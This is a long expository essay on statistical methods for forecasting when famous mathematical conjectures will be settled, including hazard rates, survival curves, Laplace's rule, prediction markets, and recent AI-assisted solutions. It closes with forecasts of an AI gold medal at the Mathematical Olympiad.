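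Long waits are underrepresented among settled conjectures because a conjecture that took 200 years must have been posed at least 200 years ago, when people posed far fewer. If the number posed annually grows by 2% a year, the frequency of a wait of τ years among settled conjectures is proportional to e^(−0.02τ) × *f*(τ), where *f* is the true distribution of waits. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, *f* falls by 1% with each additional year of waiting, and the observed frequencies fall by 3%. The settled conjectures would then have taken 33 years on average, although the true average wait is 100. An estimate based only on solved problems would therefore make the hazard rate three times too high.

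Hisano and Sornette found that their curve for open conjectures lay above the limit that growth of 2% a year sets for any distribution of waits. They concluded that the list was missing many conjectures with waits of moderate length. After they removed every case of less than 20 years, both curves lay on the limit, apart from the four longest waits.

To estimate the hazard rate, the researchers simulated catalogues of conjectures. A computer generated the year each conjecture was posed, with 2% growth, and drew its waiting time at random from a chosen distribution. The researchers adjusted the distribution until the simulated catalogue resembled the real one and had the same ratio of settled to open conjectures, 42 to 80. The paper does not explain those two numbers, but they fit the list once the short cases are removed.

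The ratio of settled to open conjectures nearly determines the estimated hazard rate. If the stock of open conjectures grows by 2% a year while mathematicians settle 1% of it each year, the list will eventually hold one settled conjecture for every two open ones. At the same growth rate, the ratio of 42 to 80, which leaves out the short waits, implies a hazard rate of 1.05%. The full list's ratio of 60 to 84 implies 1.4%, so the headline figure of 1% depends on that omission.

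The model also gives an estimate of how many conjectures might be missing from the list. If 42 settled and 80 open conjectures have passed the age of 20, there should be about 34 more that were settled within 20 years and 66 open ones younger than that. The list seems to have had 18 of the first group and 4 of the second. New conjectures need time to become famous enough for a Wikipedia list, and most of those settled quickly never appear on one.

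Hisano and Sornette tried four distributions of waiting times. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate. In the lognormal and inverse Gaussian distributions, the hazard rate rises and then falls. The Burr type III distribution gives many short waits and a few very long ones. The table below uses the paper's parameters, in years, to show what each distribution implies for a problem posed in 1971. These implications are not in the paper.

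| Distribution | Best parameters | Half settled within | Chance of settlement within 53 years | Chance between 2012 and 2024, if still open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | rate 0.01 | 69 years | 41% | 11% |
| Lognormal | μ = 4.2, σ = 1.2 | 67 years | 42% | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | λ = 170, μ = 72.25 | 60 years | 42% | 21% |
| Burr type III | c = 0.5, d = 3 | 15 years | 68% | 9% |

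The exponential fitted slightly better than distributions with a longer tail, but the differences were not significant. Hisano and Sornette chose it because it was the simplest. Using only the exponential hides the uncertainty shown in the last column, since 144 conjectures were too few to distinguish a 9% chance from a 21% chance.

Hisano and Sornette acknowledge in their abstract that mathematics changed too much over the period, and left too little data, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion", and that they merely could not reject the 1% rate. About half a dozen settled conjectures lay well off the simulated curve. They also do not discuss a mismatch in the fit. After the short cases were gone, both curves fell by about 2% a year, but 2% growth and a 1% hazard rate together should make them fall by 3%. The journal version (Hisano and Sornette, 2013) has a more doubtful title, *Challenges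 to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

### The 41% forecast for P versus NP

Despite these doubts, Hisano and Sornette's best guess was a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They wrote that they had combined the 1% rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians. They called the New Scientist figure "rather optimistic but still of the right order of magnitude".

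The 41% is exactly what the constant rate gives without any growth, if the clock starts in 1971:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 41%.

That is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 falls at some point in its first 53 years. But in 2012 everyone knew that P versus NP had survived the first 41 of them. With a constant hazard rate those years have no effect on the future, so only the twelve years from 2012 to 2024 count:

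1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 11%.

The paper does not include this second figure, but it follows from the paper's rate, and it is the one a forecaster in 2012 needed.

The 41% figure might still hold if the hazard rate grew with the number of mathematicians. If the rate grows by 2% a year, as it might if twice as many mathematicians had twice the chance of solving a problem, the result depends on when the rate was 1%.

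| Hazard rate | Chance of a solution between 1971 and 2024 | Chance between 2012 and 2024, if still open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 41% | 11% |
| 1% in 1971, then growing by 2% a year | 61% | 27% |
| 1% in 2012, growing by 2% a year before and after | 34% | 13% |

No version gives 41% for the remaining twelve years. Reaching 41% would take a constant rate of 4.4% a year, more than four times the rate Hisano and Sornette estimated. In their simulations, growth affected how many conjectures people posed but not the chance of settling each one, so the third column of the first row follows their model most closely.

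P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024, which gives Brier scores of 0.25 for New Scientist's 50%, 0.17 for the 41%, and 0.01 for the 11%. One event is weak evidence. The 11% implied an 89% chance of this outcome and the 41% implied a 59% chance, so the outcome favors the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1. The better reason to prefer the 11% is that the 41% applies to the problem as it stood in 1971.

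### The AI Impacts survival curve

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, built its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and in 2020 marked those whose status had changed. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to calculate a survival curve from the list.

A small table with real dates shows the effect of including the open conjectures. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, list conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960, including these four:

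- the Adams conjecture (1963, proved in 1971)
- the Weil conjectures (1949, proved in 1973)
- a conjecture of William Burnside (1902, proved in 1962)
- the Heawood conjecture (1890, proved in 1968)

The four waits are 8, 24, 60 and 78 years, an average of 42.5. The list suits Kang and colleagues' purpose of measuring the growth of knowledge, but it has the same fault as the 18 problems in New Scientist as a guide to waiting times, because it leaves out unsolved problems. A fuller list would add four famous problems that were open in 2020: P versus NP (49 years old), the Collatz conjecture about a simple rule for whole numbers (83), the Riemann hypothesis (161), and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (278).

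| Age in years | Conjecture settled | Number that reached this age open | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Adams | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 24 | Weil | 7 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 60 | Burnside | 5 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 78 | Heawood | 4 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |

P versus NP was only 49 years old in 2020, so it drops out of the sample before age 60. A survival curve based only on the four proved conjectures reaches zero at 78 years, but with the open problems included, 45% are still open at that age. The eight problems had been open for a combined 741 years and four were settled, which gives a yearly rate of 0.54%, or a half-life of 128 years. These eight are hand-picked, so the half-life only illustrates how much the open cases matter.

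The date a conjecture was posed can be uncertain. In 1962 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved a conjecture about a class of symmetries called groups of odd order. The conjecture is usually dated to a remark Burnside made in 1911, which makes the wait 51 years instead of 60.

Bergal found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fitted the whole list, which implies a hazard rate of 0.59% a year and an average wait of 169 years. The page's summary rounds the half-life to "about 100 years". The spreadsheet function used for the fit works on logarithms, so it had to leave out the last point, at 750 years, where the share of conjectures still open is zero. The fitted curve gives 1.2% at that age, and Bergal judged that the missing point agreed with it reasonably well. The method gives every point the same weight, although the late points rest on very few conjectures.

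Unlike the method of Hisano and Sornette, Kaplan–Meier needs no estimate of how fast people pose new conjectures. A surge of young problems adds cases at low ages without distorting the later part of the curve. The next table converts each published estimate into a probability usable by a forecaster starting in 2012.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Half-life | Chance of solving P versus NP between 2012 and 2024 |
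|---|---|---|---|
| New Scientist, as a 50% chance over the 14 years after 2010 | 4.8% | 14 years | 45% |
| New Scientist, as a 50% chance over the 53 years after 1971 | 1.3% | 53 years | 15% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 69 years | 11% |
| Bergal | 0.59% | 117 years | 7% |

With about 60 settled conjectures, chance alone gives a rate an error of roughly 25% either way, so an estimate of 1% has a range of 0.75% to 1.25%. Bergal's estimate lies outside that range, even though both lists came from Wikipedia. The choice of conjectures and the method of fitting the curve probably explain more of the difference between the estimates than chance does.

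A researcher who went through the AI Impacts data in 2022 thought it odd that they contained no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020. Mathematicians did settle named conjectures in those years. In 2019, for example, Yaroslav Shitov disproved Hedetniemi's 1966 conjecture about coloring networks. If the list had 84 open conjectures in 2014, as Hisano and Sornette's did in 2012, a rate of 0.59% a year would produce three settlements in six years, and the chance of none would be 5%. At 1% a year, the chance of none would be under 1%. Missed solutions would make the estimated rate too low, but adding three settlements to 60 would raise it by only 5%, shortening the half-life from 117 years to about 111.

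AI Impacts collected these data because of what they might imply about AI. Bergal says that if open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics, the waiting times could serve as a starting estimate for how long the AI problems will take. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used the data to help set a starting value for the yearly chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Davidson drew on four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build, the technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, developments that transformed work and society, and famous conjectures. The conjectures gave a yearly chance of about 1 in 170.

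Davidson thought conjectures had the best data of the four reference classes but were the least informative, because he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like developing AGI. His own central value was 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and it gave a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. His calculation uses a version of Laplace's rule, which lowers the yearly chance with each year that passes without success. The AI Impacts curve, which supplied the 1 in 170, has the same rate however long a conjecture has been open.

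### Does a conjecture's age matter?

Whether the yearly chance should fall with age was the subject of the blog post by Lipton and Regan. They set the constant 1% rate against the argument from a random moment, a version of the Doomsday argument that some philosophers have used to estimate how long humanity will last. If you learn of a thing at a random moment of its life, when it is *t* years old, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more years is

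*t* / (*t* + *x*).

This is because a remaining life of more than *x* years means that you arrived before the fraction *t*/(*t* + *x*) of the whole life had passed. The chance of this is 75% when *x* is *t*/3 and 25% when *x* is 3*t*, so the remaining life has a 50% chance of falling between *t*/3 and 3*t*. For a 90% chance, the limits are *t*/19 and 19*t*.

Lipton and Regan first dated P versus NP from 1956, when the logician Kurt Gödel described the problem in a letter to John von Neumann. That made the problem 63 years old in 2019, so the argument gave a 50% chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208.

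Regan then applied the argument to himself. He had learned of the problem in 1979, eight years after its 1971 date, so he would have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. By 2019 the problem had stayed open for another 40 years, and by the argument the chance of its lasting that long was one in six. Lipton had heard of the problem within weeks or months of its appearance, so in his case a prediction made with 99.9% confidence would have failed. But he had hardly learned of it at a random moment, since he heard the news early because he worked in the field.

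The post puts the start of the conflict at 87 years, the age at which the two methods give almost the same chance that a conjecture stays open for 29 more years. But the age at which they start to disagree depends on how far ahead one looks. The Doomsday argument implies that a conjecture *t* years old has a yearly chance of being solved of about 1/*t*, so for the coming year it agrees with a 1% rate at age 100. The two methods give the same median time to a solution at age 69. P versus NP is 55 years old in 2026, counting from 1971, so its median is 55 more years under the Doomsday argument and 69 under the 1% rate. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the problem itself.

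Lipton and Regan also say that a 2% rate fits better once conjectures settled in under 20 years are excluded, which would bring the conflict forward to an age of 43. This seems to be a misreading, because the 2% line in the figure they reproduce is the limit that comes from growth in the number of conjectures. Hisano and Sornette kept 1% as their estimate of the hazard rate.

The survival curves can test the Doomsday argument, under which half of all conjectures that reach any given age should last to twice that age. With Bergal's 117-year half-life, 55% of the conjectures open at 100 years last to 200, but only 31% of those open at 200 last to 400. The good fit of Bergal's curve is therefore evidence for a constant rate, but it is weak because so few conjectures are that old and because Hisano and Sornette found only a slight advantage for exponential tails.

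The conjectures that stayed open longest are evidence against a constant rate of solution. The honeycomb conjecture, that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, was on record by 36 BC, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a half-life of 117 years, about one conjecture in 170,000 would stay open that long, but far fewer than 170,000 ancient conjectures are known.

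Both methods make sense if some conjectures are harder than others. Suppose half of them have a 2% chance of being solved each year and the other half 0.2%, and neither chance ever changes. The average rate starts at 1.1%. After a century, 86% of the conjectures still open are hard ones, and the average rate has dropped to 0.46%. After three centuries it is 0.21%. The rate falls because conjectures that stay open longer are more likely to have been hard from the beginning. How fast it should fall depends on how much conjectures differ in difficulty. The Doomsday formula doesn't take those differences into account, but it happens to fit a case in which they are enormous.

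In the post, Lipton and Regan also asked whether a conjecture takes longer to resolve when experts are evenly divided on whether it is true. They could not test this because, apart from Gasarch's polls, there was hardly any record of expert opinion on open problems.

### What the lists leave out

All of these estimates rely on conjectures that people remember, which can bias them in either direction. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone settled it, and that recent solutions get extra attention. Both effects would put too many settled conjectures on a list and make the estimated rate of solution too high. But some conjectures become famous because they have resisted proof for decades, so a list also includes too many that stay open for a long time, which makes the rate too low.

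Counting the years before a conjecture became famous makes the rate at which famous conjectures are settled look too low. Imagine a list of 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians have settled 60 over a combined 6,000 years of waiting, a rate of 1% a year. Suppose that a conjecture had to stay open for ten years before it could be listed. Then 1,440 of the 6,000 years should be left out, because a conjecture settled in its first ten years would never have been listed, and the proper rate is 60 out of 4,560, or 1.3% a year. Medical statisticians meet the same problem when patients join a study some time after falling ill, and they count each patient's time from the day of joining. Doing this for conjectures would require the year each one became famous, which is harder to find than the year someone posed it.

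The missing easy conjectures affect a forecast about P versus NP less than one about a new conjecture. P versus NP was already 41 years old in 2012, and most easy problems would have been solved by that age. Hisano and Sornette thought their list was missing conjectures that took a few years to a few decades to solve. New conjectures should therefore be solved at a much higher rate than 1%, at least in their early years.

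Lists of open problems also lag behind the literature. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe Thomas Bloom's website, which tracks the conjectures Paul Erdős posed. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them open. A search of the literature found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Each missed solution leaves a solved problem counted as still open, which lowers the estimated rate of solution. But ten is few compared with the 420 problems that the site did not count as open, and a famous conjecture is less likely to have a solution nobody noticed.

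The growth in the number of mathematicians is harder to allow for. More mathematicians should solve problems faster, but they also pose more of them. In the model of Hisano and Sornette, each mathematician poses the same number of conjectures a year, so the number of people available for each open problem stays about the same. This supports a constant rate of solution, at least for an average conjecture, but it is a poor argument for a few famous problems, which may attract much of the extra effort.

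Hisano and Sornette's data contain a hint that the rate rose. The total number of conjectures solved grew by about 3.5% a year, and the total number posed by about 2%. If the number of open problems also grew by about 2% a year, then each one's chance of being solved in a given year rose by about 1.5% annually and doubled in 46 years. But even at a constant rate, solutions grow faster than conjectures for a while when a list starts out nearly empty, because there are few old problems to solve at first. Hisano and Sornette thought they would need a better model of when people posed conjectures before they could detect any change in productivity.

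Better tools probably raise the rate unevenly. Ivan Gusev, commenting on the post by Lipton and Regan, suggested that the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives and then falls as people exhaust what it can do. If so, a rate averaged over two centuries would be too low just after a new tool arrives and too high once its effect has faded.

AI is such a tool, and it arrived after all three estimates. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had put on a list of 18 major problems in 1998. The conjecture says that if a certain measure of how a function built from polynomials stretches space is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another function of the same kind reverses it. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939, so it had been open for 87 years. At the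 rates estimated in 2012 and 2020, its chance of being settled in any one year was between 1 in 170 and 1 in 100. Those rates imply that mathematicians would settle one conjecture on a list of 84 every one to two years on average, so a single case cannot show that AI has raised the rates.

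## A dated test on 206 open conjectures, set in 2022

In November 2022 Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, collected 206 open conjectures, gave each a probability of being settled based only on its age, and promised to count the solutions after three, five and ten years. He described the plan in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023) on his blog, Measure is unceasing. The survival statistics of 2010 to 2020 had described conjectures whose outcomes were already known, and the dated forecasts drawn from them for mathematics all concerned P versus NP.

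### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from its record alone. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It assumes that before the first trial, every value of the underlying chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule with billiard balls. Suppose you roll one ball and draw a line where it stops. The line's position represents the unknown chance of success, and each later ball that stops to the left of the line is a success. If two balls have stopped on the left and three on the right, the five balls and the line divide the table into seven gaps, and the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Three of the gaps are to the left of the line, so the chance of a success is 3/7.

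For a conjecture, each year is a ball, and a success is a year in which somebody settles it. If it has been open for *t* years, the line is to the left of all *t* balls. That happens with probability 1/(*t* + 1), because any of the *t* + 1 objects could have been the leftmost. For the conjecture to stay open another *k* years, the line must be the leftmost of *t* + *k* + 1 objects. Dividing the two probabilities gives the chance that a conjecture still open today lasts *k* more years, (*t* + 1)/(*t* + *k* + 1). The chance that somebody settles it within *k* years is therefore

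1 − (*t* + 1)/(*t* + *k* + 1) = *k*/(*t* + *k* + 1),

which is 1/(*t* + 2) for the next year.

P versus NP was 51 years old in 2022, so its chance of being solved was 1/53 (1.9%) within one year and 3/55 (5.5%) within three. The Riemann hypothesis was 163 years old, so its chance was 5/169 (3.0%) within five years. A constant rate of 1% a year would give 3.0% for P versus NP over three years and 4.9% for the Riemann hypothesis over five.

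The starting assumption is hard to defend for famous problems, since it gives a new conjecture a 50% chance of being settled in its first year. It also implies that somebody will eventually settle every conjecture, because *k*/(*t* + *k* + 1) approaches 100% as *k* grows. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant that allows for a pattern that never breaks. For conjectures, it starts with a 50% probability that nobody will ever settle a given conjecture, and the chance for the next year becomes 1/(*t* + 2)². For P versus NP that is 0.04%, 53 times lower than Laplace's figure. Arbital makes a related point about Laplace's own example, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one, but someone who knows how the sun works can make a much better estimate.

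### The list and the predictions

Sempere took his conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics as it stood on 1 November 2022. He uploaded the data six days later as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*. He left out problems without a full article or a long section in another article, because their dates and later progress would be hard to trace. He also dropped the combinatorial games and many conjectures about prime numbers. Where several problems were equivalent, he used the date of the oldest. Many other dates are approximate. If a conjecture turned out to have been settled before November 2022, he would remove it and not count it as a success.

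His program, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, calculated each conjecture's chance of being solved and ran 10,000 simulations, with an independent random draw for every conjecture. The table compares the results with the averages that the two constant rates from the earlier studies would give for 206 conjectures.

| Count due | Laplace's rule, average | 90% range | 98% range | Average at 1% a year | Average at 0.59% a year |
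|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| November 2027 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| November 2032 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 19.7 | 11.8 |

An average of 10.7 out of 206 is a 5.2% chance per conjecture over three years, which is what the rule gives a conjecture about 54 years old. Sempere wrote that a count outside the 99% range would make him more skeptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields, and that he would then look for a way to repair it.

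### Solutions since November 2022

Sempere's page still promised the three-year check in August 2026, nine months after it was due, and gave no result. A rough count is possible from well-known problems that were open in November 2022 and that somebody has settled since. Up to November 2025, people settled five:

- the einstein problem, whether a single shape can tile the plane but only in patterns that never repeat (David Smith, Joseph Myers, Craig Kaplan and Chaim Goodman-Strauss)
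- the telescope conjecture in topology, which Robert Burklund, Jeremy Hahn, Ishan Levy and Tomer Schlank disproved
- the Egan conjecture, about when a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, fits between two spheres (Sergei Drozdov)
- the bunkbed conjecture about random networks, which Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Alexander Zimin disproved
- the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture in the mathematics of waves, which Hannah Cairo disproved

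AI settled none in those three years. In 2026, AI systems settled thirteen, alone or with people directing them:

- Anthropic's Claude models: the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and with it the related Dixmier conjecture; the question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure; the invariant subspace problem; and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and with it the original one
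- OpenAI's internal systems: a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and the Navier–Stokes problem
- Mathematicians and others using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: Sendov's conjecture, Crouzeix's conjecture, the Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala conjecture, the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and Talagrand's convexity conjecture

| Period | By people | By AI or with heavy AI help | Average under Laplace's rule |
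|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to November 2025 | 5 | 0 | 10.7 |
| December 2025 to early December 2026 | 0 | 13 | about 3.4 |
| Whole period | 5 | 13 | about 14 |

The count could be too high or too low, because it is not based on a check of each of the 206 entries. Sempere's filters may have removed some of these eighteen problems. Other solutions are probably missing, since public lists are updated slowly. One list still showed the telescope conjecture as open in December 2026, although the Clay Mathematics Institute had given an award that year to the mathematicians who disproved it. OpenAI published 372 results in October 2026 that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Some of those may concern conjectures on Sempere's list.

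The count leaves out four doubtful cases. Someone using the name NeuralReformist disproved the Petersen coloring conjecture in July 2026, a month before six mathematicians did, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Mathematicians still dispute part of the Carathéodory conjecture about the curvature of surfaces. The Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, was proved in three dimensions in 2025 but is open in higher ones. The counterexample to Eremenko's conjecture appeared in a journal in 2025 but had been public since 2021, so Sempere's rule would exclude it.

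If five was the true number in November 2025, it was just below the 90% range. Five would also be about six times as likely under a constant rate of 1% a year as under Laplace's rule. A year later the total was eighteen, within the rule's expected range of roughly 8 to 20 after four years. That agreement is a coincidence, because people solved problems at about half the predicted speed for three years, and then AI solved them at nearly four times the predicted speed for one.

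### Objections to the experiment

When Sempere posted the experiment, one reader objected that Laplace's rule doesn't specify a unit of time. Sempere counted each year as one trial, but he could have counted months or days. The answer should not depend on this choice, but for a conjecture posed today, the rule puts the chance of a solution within a year at 1/2 if a trial is a year, 12/13 if it is a month and 365/366 if it is a day.

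Sempere replied that the unit hardly matters for conjectures that are already old. With *d* trials a year, the chance of a solution within *k* years is

*k*/(*t* + *k* + 1/*d*).

For a conjecture 20 years old, yearly trials give a 4.5% chance of a solution in the next year, and monthly trials give 4.7%. The objector, who had thought all the conjectures were new, accepted this. As the trials get shorter, the formula approaches *k*/(*t* + *k*). That limit is the Doomsday argument that Lipton and Regan applied to P versus NP, so Sempere's experiment also tests that argument on a list of conjectures.

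The same reader doubted that a result about mathematics would show much about how well the rule works elsewhere. For example, Laplace's rule gives a newborn a 50% chance of dying within a year and a 90-year-old a chance of about 1%, although the 90-year-old is far more likely to die. The rule can work only where things become less likely to end as they get older, as in a mixture of easy and hard conjectures.

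Another reader's objection turned out to matter more. Solutions to different conjectures are correlated, so the experiment is closer to one draw from a distribution of yearly rates than to 206 separate draws. Sempere agreed but still expected to learn something from the experiment. He also said he had come to like the rule less, because it may miss the inner structure of what it predicts.

His program treated the conjectures as independent, which makes the ranges too narrow. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that conjectures are solved at half the expected rate for three years and a one-third chance that they are solved at double the expected rate. The average stays at 10.7, but the 90% range widens from 6–16 to about 2–26. Almost any three-year count would then be consistent with the rule.

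The solutions of 2026 were correlated in this way. Thirteen came within a year because the same few AI systems had become good enough at mathematics, and two followed directly from others. Settling the Jacobian conjecture also settled Dixmier's conjecture, and the Riemann hypothesis is a special case of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

### A market on 129 conjectures

Sempere wondered whether prediction markets could beat Laplace's rule on his list. The closest thing to that comparison is *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a market that the mathematician Floris van Doorn opened in August 2025 on Manifold, where people bet with play money. It covers the 129 open problems on Wikipedia's list of conjectures as of 1 August 2025, a different page from the one Sempere used. Traders bet separately on each year. If somebody posts a valid proof found by AI,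 every option for a later year resolves YES.

| Date of price | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| December 2025 | 3% | 13% | 23% |
| April 2026 | closed | 29% | 42% |
| June 2026 | closed | 21% | not recorded |

CoinRithm's page on the market, which tracks prices from several sites, showed only 31 forecasters in June 2026. Some prices contradicted each other. The October prices implied a chance of only one percentage point for the whole of 2026. In April, traders put 68% on a solution before 2032 but 66% on one before 2033, although any solution before 2032 would also be before 2033.

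If each of the 129 conjectures has a 1% chance of being settled in a year, the chance that somebody settles at least one is 1 − 0.99^129, or 73%. The 13% chance that traders gave AI in December 2025 therefore implies that they expected AI to account for about a tenth of the solutions, provided that the total stayed at its historical rate. The 29% they gave in April, with less than nine months left, implies about a third.

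Under van Doorn's rules, a collaboration counts only if AI did more than 90% of the work, though people may rewrite the proof to make it easier to read. Older kinds of logic-solving program count as AI, but translating a problem for them counts as human work. In March 2026 he added that where a problem has several parts or versions, AI must prove all of them or the strongest one. He also reserved the right to treat a proof as a collaboration if it relies on human work less than three months old, and he promised not to bet.

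In July 2026 AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is on the list. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the counterexample, a function whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced it, and somebody had checked it in Lean by the next morning. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem, which is surely less than 10% of the work. The two-dimensional case is still open, so whether the result counts depends on whether van Doorn takes the statement for all dimensions as the strongest version.

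There is less doubt about two other problems on the list. An internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and internal Claude models to 20 November. Under the rules, the option for a solution before 2027 should resolve YES once most mathematicians accept one of the proofs and van Doorn judges that AI did enough of the work. It does not seem to have officially resolved by early December 2026.

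If the market resolves YES, the December 2025 price will have a Brier score of 0.76, the April price 0.50 and the June price 0.62. Traders would then have moved the wrong way between April and June, even though an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős conjecture in May, according to Roytburg. That conjecture was not on van Doorn's list, but its disproof was direct evidence that AI could settle problems of this kind.

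### The same rule for general AI

Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast of artificial general intelligence used the same rule with a different starting value. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes his model as a series of trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. In place of Laplace's 50% for the first trial, Davidson put his 1 in 300. He called such starting estimates "semi-informative". If the chance in the first year is 1/*m* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance within the next *k* years is

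*k*/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1).

Setting *m* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson counted years from 1956, when AI research began as a field, so *n* was 64 in 2020. With *m* at 300, the formula gives 16/379, which is his 4% probability of general AI by 2036. Laplace's rule would have given 16/81, or 20%.

A reader of the same explainer on the forum LessWrong called this approach useless, because it makes no sense to speak of a first trial with a definite chance of success. The objection is weaker for conjectures, which at least have a date when somebody posed them, but their first-year chance is just as hard to know. Sempere proposed estimating that chance from the results. If the three-year count is five, an *m* of about 68 fits. The adjusted rule would predict about eight solutions by November 2027, but the rough count had already reached eighteen by December 2026. Fitting the rule to three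 years of human work would have made its next forecast worse.

Davidson also tried counting trials in units other than years, such as one researcher's work for a year or the computing power used for AI. This matters when effort grows quickly, because a single year can then contain many trials. According to a summary of his report for Coefficient Giving, his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% depending on the assumptions.

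Counting trials by effort instead of by year also has a large effect on the estimates for conjectures. Suppose AI agents put as much effort into a conjecture in one year as people had in all the years before. The number of new trials, *k*, then equals the number of past trials, *t*, and *k*/(*t* + *k* + 1) is almost 50%, whatever the conjecture's age. A forecaster who had counted effort in 2022 would still have needed to predict how much effort AI would supply, and how much an hour of an AI agent's work would contribute compared with an hour of a mathematician's.

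## Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

The conjectures on Sempere's list had no known solutions in 2022. Forecasters had also been asking when AI would solve hard problems that already have solutions. The best-known source of such problems is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for students under 20. From 2021, many people forecast the date or probability of the first AI gold medal at the IMO. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

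### What a gold medal takes

The contest began in 1959. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day, and each problem is worth seven points. They must write full proofs without logical errors or missing conditions (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), so a correct final answer is not enough. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (counting and arranging things). Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest and 3 and 6 the hardest.

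Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold, which usually requires solving four or five problems, according to Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. In 2025, 67 of 630 contestants won gold and five had perfect scores, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

The contest suits forecasters because it has a fixed date and its problems are new each year, so an AI system cannot have memorised the answers. Its weakness is that results depend partly on luck. The exam's content and difficulty change so much that comparing AI models across two years is close to impossible, according to *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest.

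### Christiano against Yudkowsky

In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps. They wanted a question on which they disagreed and that would resolve within a few years, but Yudkowsky said he could hardly find any event that he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely.

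They settled on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky first gave "at least 16%" as the chance that an AI would meet it. He then noticed a rule requiring the system to be open-source before the contest begins. He thought a practical obstacle like this could make a forecast fail even if the ability existed, so he restated his forecast as "a >16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

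Christiano's first reaction was that gold was well over five years away, but he raised his probability after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes his forecast from February 2022. He gave a 4% chance that, for one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. For a gold medal he wrote, "Maybe I'll go 8%".

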